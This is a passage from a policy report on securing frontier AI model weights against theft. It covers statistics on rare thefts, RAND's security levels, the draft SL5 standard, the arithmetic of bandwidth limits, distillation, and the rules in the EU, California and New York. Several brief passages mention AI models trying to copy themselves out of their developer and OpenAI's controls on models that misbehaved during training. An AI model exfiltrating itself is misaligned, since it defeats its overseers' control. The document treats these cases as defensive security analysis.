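Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With no events in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The exact limit here is 9.5%. A record this long would show no thefts about 21% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 55% of the time if it were 2%. The record is therefore consistent with both a theft somewhere in the industry every couple of years and no risk.

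This calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. But a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, and a government that stole a model would have little reason to announce it. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year later, through the press. If only one theft in three became public, the same absence of publicly known thefts would be consistent with a true rate of almost 30% a year.

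Comparing developers with and without a control is even less promising. A standard formula gives the number of developer-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a cut in the annual theft rate from 10% to 5% would take 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430, developer-years per group. With ten developers split into two groups of five, the study would last 86 years. Detecting a cut from 10% to 1% would still take about 100 developer-years per group, or 20 years. If thefts are rarer, the study would need more data, with a cut from 1% to 0.5% requiring about 4,700 developer-years per group.

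Even these numbers are optimistic, because developers share suppliers and attackers, so their risks aren't independent. Developers also tend to adopt the same controls at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. A few more years of data will therefore not provide claims-style evidence on weight theft. Regulators will have to rely on results from other firms or on experts, or test developers' defences directly.

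### How AI developers differ from insured firms

How much can be borrowed depends on which difference between the two groups matters for a given finding:

| | Insured firms | Frontier AI developers | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Mostly criminals who want money | Also states, insiders and AI models under test | Which weaknesses let attackers in, but not how much fixing them lowers the risk |
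| Asset | Systems and data that the firm needs to operate | A file that a thief needs to copy only once | Results on keeping intruders out and catching them early, but not on recovery |
| Loss | Mostly borne by the firm and its insurer | Largely borne by outsiders | Very little from claim severity |
| Number of firms | Thousands | Perhaps ten | Nothing that requires comparing developers with each other |
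| Internal controls | Partly covered by questionnaires | Special limits on who and what can read the weights | The finding that coverage matters, but no estimates for the special limits |

A criminal who is stopped by MFA or a patched VPN can move on to an easier firm, which is part of the reduction that insurers measure. A state that wants a particular model has a reason to keep trying. A control that stops 99% of attempts has an 18% chance of letting at least one through in 20 independent attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. A foreign intelligence service can also spend far more than the roughly $750 per account that the attackers in Google's study charged, or it can recruit an employee instead.

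*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts that state threats exceed what any single company can handle. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, so they have an interest in more security spending. But the paper went through independent peer review at RAND, and its point about states is hard to dispute. For example, a company can't collect its own foreign intelligence on who is planning to attack it.

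Defenders have less time to stop the theft of model weights than to stop ransomware. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes an earlier analysis that stolen weights could let a thief use a model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy on a one-gigabit connection and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits. At-Bay's MDR team contained an attack within 15 minutes, which would have been fast enough on the slower connection and slightly too late on the faster one. The case for round-the-clock monitoring therefore carries over to AI developers, but they have less room for delay. Stopping ransomware on the second day still prevents most of the damage, whereas finding weight theft that late prevents none of it, and backups don't help.

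Who bears the loss matters most for who should decide how much to spend. As an invented example, suppose that a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $10 billion, and that a control costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The control would save the developer an expected $5 million a year, $15 million less than it costs. It would also save outsiders an expected $100 million a year, so society would gain $85 million overall. Bengio and colleagues make the same general point that developers bear only some of the potential losses from AI risks. Requiring only the controls that an insurer says pay for themselves would therefore set the standard too low for AI developers.

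Because there are few developers, it also matters more if attackers switch targets. Suppose five developers have models of similar ability, each with a 10% yearly chance of theft. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 41%. If four of them cut their risk to 1% and the fifth does nothing, the chance falls to about 14%. But if the attacker then concentrates on the fifth and raises its risk to 30%, the overall chance is 33%, and most of the reduction is lost. A requirement that covers every developer with a comparable model therefore reduces the risk of theft more than very strong security at one of them.

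Little of the research covers the controls closest to the weights. Scans can't detect which employees or programs can read a weight file, and insurers have no reason to ask about this in their questionnaires. At other firms, MFA and EDR worked better when they covered every account and every machine. The same is probably true of restrictions on access to weights, because a thief can still steal the model if a developer restricts only 95% of its copies.

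Evidence on how attackers get in carries over best to AI developers. Spies and ransomware gangs can both enter through an exposed login page or an unpatched server, and the Hacktron intrusion began with that kind of weakness. The trials of phishing training should also carry over reasonably well, since an AI developer's staff read email much as hospital staff do, though engineers may be harder to fool and state attackers may write better emails.

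### What AI does to the results on patching

All the larger studies of patching use data from before AI models could do much of an attacker's work. Marsh McLennan's figure of 36% fewer events, for example, comes from claims in 2020 and 2021.

AI models can now turn many published flaws into working attacks. ExploitGym, a benchmark by researchers at Berkeley and other universities, tests whether a model can write an exploit from a report of a real vulnerability. Its 898 cases come from software such as the Linux kernel. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%), according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Attackers use only a small share of vulnerabilities, partly because writing an exploit takes skill and time. If models make it easier and faster, that share could rise, and a team that patches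 only the most likely targets would miss more of the vulnerabilities attackers use.

Keeping the strongest models' abilities from the public may not help for long. AI companies have tried to do this since April 2026, but Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that nothing in the Hugging Face attack was exclusive to the leading companies' models. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after their first discovery, according to their post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

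Apart from Microsoft's estimate of less than ten days, good figures on how quickly attackers exploited new flaws in 2026 are scarce. The effect on patching is easier to see with an example. One firm installs a fix seven days after a flaw becomes public, and another takes 40 days:

| Attacks begin | Days exposed, 7-day firm | Days exposed, 40-day firm | Days of exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
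| 30 days after disclosure | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 days after | 2 | 35 | 33 |
| 1 day after | 6 | 39 | 33 |

When attacks begin sooner, fast patching avoids more days of exposure but no longer avoids all of them. The ratio between the two firms' exposure also shrinks, from 35:2 in the middle row to 39:6 in the last. A future study that reports only risk ratios could therefore make fast patching look less effective even though slow patching has become more dangerous.

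Earlier attacks also strengthen the case for hardening, which leaves less to patch. OpenAI's help forum had to be public, but hardening could have kept a flaw in it from exposing staff accounts. Hardening is also the better defence against undisclosed flaws, which have no patch, such as the one OpenAI's model found in its test environment.

Faster exploitation is not solely to blame, though. The fix for the flaw in OpenAI's forum had existed for about a year, so even an attacker working at the pace of 2021 would have had plenty of time to exploit the flaw. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

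### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms is disputed.

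On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware.

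None of this requires a break-in, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. The relevant controls are checks on who opens an account, limits on use and monitoring for suspicious patterns. These are hard to apply because the companies spread their requests across many accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts (cited in Lawfare). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which over a few months could look like normal use by a busy customer. Blocking accounts also doesn't stop a company from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to close.

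Distillation differs from stealing the weights because the copy learns only from the answers the developer allows the original to give. If the original refuses to help with a weapon, the copy gets no direct training in it, whereas someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also doubts that abilities gained through distillation will last as developers get better at detecting it, according to Axios.

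Distillation still affects how much protecting model weights is worth. If a rival can get most of a model's commercially useful abilities by asking it questions, strong protection of the weights will do less to preserve a company's or a country's lead, and will matter mainly for the dangerous abilities that the public version withholds. Distillation may also be one reason why no theft of weights has come to light, since a company that can buy answers has less need to steal the model. If so, blocking distillation could make attempts to steal weights more common.

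## Expert judgement on how to protect model weights

Claims data can't show which controls prevent the theft of model weights, so developers and rule-makers have relied mostly on the judgement of security experts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known attempt to organise that judgement, defines the security levels SL1 to SL5, which companies' safety policies and some official rules have since drawn on.

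### How RAND built its five levels

The researchers interviewed 32 people about how attackers might steal weights and what could stop them. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and another four had worked at one. The remaining 14 were security specialists from government and industry, including two experts on insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the most important operations of the strongest states. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw, bribing an employee or picking up signals that leak from hardware. They normally included an attack only if it had worked against a real target. For example, the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass got in through an employee's personal computer, using a software flaw that the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.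 The researchers made exceptions for some AI-specific attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few methods that several experts said states use but could not document publicly.

The experts then helped score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with each attack against a hypothetical average technology company with basic security. Defences against an attack went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker groups but feasible for states, so a developer needs defences against those eight only at SL4 or SL5. Further rounds of consultation adjusted the lists.

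Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | MFA, regular software updates, endpoint security, logs of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of every copy, security keys for sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
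| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection against signals leaking from hardware, strict limits on suppliers |

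SL1 and SL2 consist largely of controls that insurers also ask about, so a developer can justify many of these controls with evidence from ordinary firms. From SL3 upwards, many of the measures concern the weights themselves, and no insurance claims data cover these measures. Restricted software, for instance, lets a researcher run experiments on a model but has no function for copying it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's administrator can't read it.

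RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten and the layers fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through two layers and one in 10,000 gets through four. But suppose one attack in 200 can bypass every layer, perhaps because the attacker has bribed an administrator who controls them all. More layers then can't push the success rate below one in 200, so removing that shared weakness would help more than adding a fifth layer.

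### How the experts could be wrong

The researchers scored how easily attackers could succeed against a company with basic security, but didn't estimate how much each control would reduce the chance of success. A developer at SL3 therefore has the controls that experts expect to stop a criminal syndicate, but nobody has measured how often those controls stop one.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought that the measures in SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between views that can't all be correct. The experts also agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones provide the most protection. The practitioners that Axon and colleagues surveyed also had difficulty judging which ordinary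 controls provide the most protection.

Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access has a 0.1% yearly chance of being recruited by a foreign intelligence service, the chance that at least one is recruited in a year is about 2% with 20 people and 39% with 500. This favours a small group, but only if one person can take the weights alone. Restricted software and requiring a second person's approval would reduce the risk without taking researchers off their work.

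The levels could be too lax. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the list of attacks probably has gaps. More than half of the interviewees came from the industry that would have to pay for the measures. But the levels could also be too strict, because people who work in security may be inclined to recommend more of it. One of the six authors worked for Pattern Labs, an AI security company. Readers also can't check secret precedents.

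The scores are also more than two years old and describe what attackers could do at the time. With help from AI models, a criminal group may now be able to carry out an attack that only a state could manage in 2024. If so, the defence against that attack belongs at a lower level. The five definitions would still apply because they refer to attackers, but the lists of measures would need updating.

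Attack tests can provide some of the missing evidence. A developer can hire a skilled team to try to steal a dummy file the size of its weights, and RAND includes such exfiltration attempts at SL4. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for a similar team could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for the absence of known thefts. That margin is wide, but a developer could run ten tests in a few years, while comparing real thefts would take decades. The tests are also limited because a hired team can't threaten an engineer's family or spend years getting a spy hired.

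### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026, draft version 0.1) turns the highest security level, SL5, into a specification that engineers could start building from. Its authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that also plans to build prototypes of new security measures, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

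The paper's threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for companies whose models do AI research internally. Such a company can keep its best model off the internet, which a company selling access to the same model can't easily do.

Researchers would work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit inside it in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated zones that each occupy a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. A researcher could send a request into an enclave and get an answer, but hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Traffic between sites on the wider network would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device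 wouldn't expose the traffic.

The rules for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, are written for the case where an attacker already controls the computer the chips are plugged into. The chips would have to block that computer from reading their memory, encrypt what they send each other and resist physical tampering. Current products don't meet all of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers would have to ask for them well in advance.

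Staff would fall into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with more access to the weights. Critical operations would need two people. The supply-chain rules would require an inventory of suppliers, checks for counterfeit parts and physical inspection of important hardware. They would also require staff to keep training data from outside sources in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks.

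The draft's acknowledgements include the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Being listed doesn't mean that they endorse all of it. Three of the people acknowledged, Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, are also acknowledged in the 2024 report. This overlap makes agreement between the two documents weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

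Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, whether suitable chips will be ready in time, or whether a state could break into the encrypted links between distant sites. If those links aren't safe, developers may be unable to train one model across several data centres. Another open question is whether certification of a company's buildings means much when it comes from the company's own security chief, as the draft allows.

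The hardest question may be whether private vetting is good enough. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't search a government's intelligence files. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people, but hiring them doesn't give a company access to those files.

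Even good vetting misses some spies. Suppose a developer vets 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign service. If the vetting catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags about 21 people, only one of them a spy, and clears the other spy. The two-person rule matters because the cleared spy would still need a colleague's help, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Private vetting may therefore be adequate where no employee can do much damage alone, but it is much less adequate for the few people who design or maintain the controls, since they may be able to weaken them for everyone.

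RAND judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo, the RAND report's first author, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

### How a bandwidth limit works

Of all the measures in the draft, the limit on outbound data is the easiest to check with arithmetic. The time needed to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 gigabits a second:

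time = (8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Slower connections and larger models lengthen the theft in proportion:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 1.3 years |
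| 25 kilobits a second | 10 years | 51 years |

The effect of most security controls depends on how people behave, so technical reasoning can show that they help, but outcome data is needed to show how much. For a bandwidth limit, technical reasoning also gives the size of the effect, at least for theft over the limited connection. That effect doesn't depend on who the attacker is, how they got in or how many undisclosed flaws they know. A developer can also test the limit by trying to send a large file. This is reason enough to adopt the control without waiting for claims data, provided that several assumptions hold.

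The most important condition for a bandwidth limit to work is that the weights have no other way out. If engineers have forgotten a 1-gigabit maintenance link, a thief can copy the weights over it in 2.2 hours, whatever the limit on the main connection. A less protected copy elsewhere also lets a thief avoid the limit. Testing the main link can't reveal either problem, so the developer also needs a complete inventory of its connections and copies of the weights.

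The calculation also leaves out physical theft. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the draft standard would have staff move drives between buildings. A thief can't read an encrypted drive without the key, so the security of those transfers depends on who can get the key.

An intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in ordinary software, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it. A thief can also shrink the file first. Storing each of the model's numbers in four bits instead of eight would cut the 93 days to 46, but would make the stolen model somewhat worse.

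A slow theft can still succeed if nobody notices it. If the developer has a 5% chance each day of detecting the transfer, the chance that it stays hidden for 93 days is 0.95⁹³, or less than 1%. If the daily chance is only 1%, the thief succeeds 39% of the time. Skilled state hackers often remain in a network for years, so a limit of 1 megabit a second may be too high for a model that will stay dangerous for a long time. A limit of 25 kilobits a second would rely much less on detection. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

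How much the limit hinders legitimate use depends on how people use the model. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which could be plenty for an internal research team. At 25 kilobits a second it carries about 780, which is tight. A public service that sent a billion users 1,000 tokens a day would send out about four terabytes daily, four times the size of the weights in this example, so a simple cap couldn't allow that traffic and still keep the weights from being copied out. According to the draft, the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to be sent.

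This may explain part of the "heated debate" that RAND reports over limiting output. Some experts called such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different systems, since the case for a strict limit is strong for an unreleased model in a research enclave and weak for a popular chatbot. Limiting output also does not stop distillation.

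### What developers say they have done

Anthropic applied a version of this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as SL3. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, restrictions on what software staff computers can run, and limits on outbound bandwidth. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its announcement didn't include the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

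Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. Controls against theft can also work against a model trying to copy itself out of the company, because it would have to get the same large file through the same connections as a thief.

OpenAI's recent changes respond more directly to misbehaving models. After a series of incidents, the company said in October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate system can halt a research model's output within 35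 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Cutting the training cluster's internet connection removes one route for stealing weights during training. It doesn't protect the finished weights after that, because OpenAI has to move them to other machines before customers can use them. It also may not be the full isolation that SL5 requires, since a cluster can have no internet access and still connect to an office network that does.

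The 35-second stop could limit a theft if it also worked on bulk copying. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would get about 44 gigabytes in that time, or about 4% of a one-terabyte model. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so the amount stolen also depends on how quickly people or software notice the problem.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the RAND scale to set security targets. It recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could substantially help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets don't show what protection the company has in place.

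Public descriptions like these have the same weakness as answers to an insurer's questionnaire. They show that a company has a control, but not how many copies of the weights the control covers or how many exceptions the company has given staff.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 4, 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, meaning they could probably keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Reuters could not verify the report.

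EconoTimes' summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), also puts the companies at or just below SL3, while Mehta's, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), puts both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the FT that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

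Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an assessor outside the company can't count the people who can read the weights or test whether the bandwidth limit works. As with external scans of ordinary firms, the assessments could overrate or underrate security, because the assessor would miss hidden weaknesses as well as hidden controls.

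But Anthropic's account supports the main conclusion. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report puts two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use new chains of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers and that it is investing heavily in being able to do so. Excluding state hackers is consistent with a rating no higher than SL3. It is less clear whether the company fully meets SL3, because that level covers insiders, but RAND's example is a disgruntled employee, who is much easier to stop than a trained spy.

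Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. She is among the experts RAND thanks in its 2024 report, so her opinion is not wholly independent of the scale used for the ratings.

A single rating also doesn't show which protections are missing. SL3 requires every measure from the first three levels, so a developer that hasn't finished its software inventory and one that lets hundreds of engineers copy the weights could both fall just below it, though the second is in far more danger. Reviewers with full internal access could tell them apart, and a regulator would learn more from their list of missing measures than from the rating.

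## What AI developers are required to do, set against the evidence

Four sets of rules now apply to the safety and security of frontier AI models: a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a California law, a New York law, and an accord between six companies and the White House. Only the EU code names specific security controls.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they demand for model weights | Who checks |
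|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that choose to sign | A goal naming the attackers to stop, and a list of controls or equivalents | The EU's AI Office, mainly from the developers' own reports |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | A published description of how they secure the weights, which they must then follow | The state's Attorney General |
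| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Developers above the same thresholds whose models someone develops or uses in New York | A similar description, "in detail" | An office in the state's financial regulator, with the Attorney General bringing any lawsuit |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No named control | Auditors that the companies hire, and committees of their boards |

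### The EU Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies may comply with the AI Act by signing the code or by other means, and that from August 2, 2026 the European Commission could demand information, ask for access to models or order recalls. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the security rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

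A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That group resembles the criminal syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop, and is far weaker than the attacker in the draft SL5 standard, which has 1,000 experts and $1 billion. The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects. A leading developer could hardly deny that it expects attacks from foreign governments, but the code doesn't name them, so the AI Office might have to argue with each company that its goal should include them.

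The code then lists ordinary controls, such as MFA, regular software updates, and EDR or intrusion detection on all networks and devices. For the weights themselves, a company must keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them, and check at least every six months who and what can read them. The code also requires isolated environments for running models, because it counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office.

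A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. It also means a developer's duty to protect an older model can end when another company publishes the weights of a better one.

The code is weakest on verification. Before releasing a model, a company must give the AI Office a report on its security goal, its controls and any outside security reviews. But the code requires outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgement first, so the AI Office may see only the company's own description of its security. Checking that description would take skilled staff, and the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

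### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers all weights the company hasn't published, but a company might argue that it excludes the weights of a model customers already use.

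The law sets no minimum level of security, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. For example, a connection faster than 1 megabit a second would break a promise to limit outbound data to that speed, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" limits. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of strong security. If a control costs $100 million a year, one maximum fine is 1% of what the company saves each year by leaving it out, although being caught could also damage its reputation.

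SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign government could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to tell California. The EU code requires developers to report a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the rule that developers must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. But developers must report within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

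An earlier, stricter version of the act required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court could have judged whether a company's security was reasonable, but under the final text it can judge only whether the company described its security properly and did what it described. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The final act does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

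Neither state law directly binds the cloud companies that store weights for developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, and SB 53 defines the term the same way. A developer's framework can cover rented data centres, but if the cloud company's security fails, the state can pursue only the developer.

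### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord under which companies put their own safety controls in place and submit them to internal and independent reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The accord's supporters call it "morally binding", a phrase used in the headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms less favorably as "police yourselves".

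The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to the following, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
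| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments mentions model weights, so whether the audits cover them will depend on the standards each company writes. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for those standards. That order could help if the auditors push for demanding standards, but a company could also choose an auditor likely to accept weak ones. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

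In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, and set security conditions for some foreign data centres that would hold them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it.

### What supports each measure

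The next table sorts the main measures by the strongest support for each. "Loss data" means claims or incidents at other firms. An "engineering argument" is an explanation, based on how the technology works, of how a measure blocks a theft. "None found" means there is no loss data, no strong engineering argument, and no sign that experts consider the measure important.

| Measure | In the EU code? | Best support | Main gap |
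|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Yes | Loss data from other firms | Doesn't stop insiders or stolen sessions |
| Patching | Yes, with no deadline | Loss data from other firms | Doesn't stop attacks on undisclosed flaws |
| EDR with a monitoring team | Yes | Loss data from other firms, but weaker than for patching | A thief may finish copying within minutes |
| Register of all copies of the weights | Yes | Engineering argument | A forgotten copy has no protection |
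| Limits on who and what can read the weights | Yes, with no maximum number | Engineering argument | Experts disagree about how few people should have access |
| Egress limits (caps on outbound data) | Yes, as an example, with no speed | Engineering argument | Works only if every route out has a limit |
| Two-person approval | No | Expert judgement only | Nobody has published how often approvers catch a bad request |
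| Staff vetting | Yes | Expert judgement only | Nobody knows what share of spies it catches |
| Outside testing | Yes, where "appropriate" | Expert judgement only | A hired team can't do everything a state can |
| Training staff to spot insider threats | Yes | None found | Phishing training barely changed behaviour in trials |

The measures with loss data mostly protect the company's network, while those that protect the model weights are supported by engineering arguments or judgement. The lack of loss data doesn't make these measures less useful, as the arithmetic for egress limits shows.

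The EU code leaves out the numbers that determine how well several of these measures work. Two companies could both list an egress limit, one at 1 gigabit a second and the other at 1 megabit. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about two hours at the first company and 93 days at the second. The AI Office could ask each company to report the figure along with the name of the control.

Two-person approval is the most notable omission from the code, since RAND includes it at SL3 and Anthropic says it already uses it. A company may still adopt it to meet its security goal. But a second approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request adds no protection. A developer could cheaply measure how often approvers catch improper requests by sending them fake ones, as employers do with phishing emails. If the approvers rejected 90 of 100 fake requests, the true rejection rate for similar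 requests would probably be between 83% and 94%. A clever insider would write more convincing requests, but the test would at least identify approvers who don't read what they approve.

### How strong the evidence has to be

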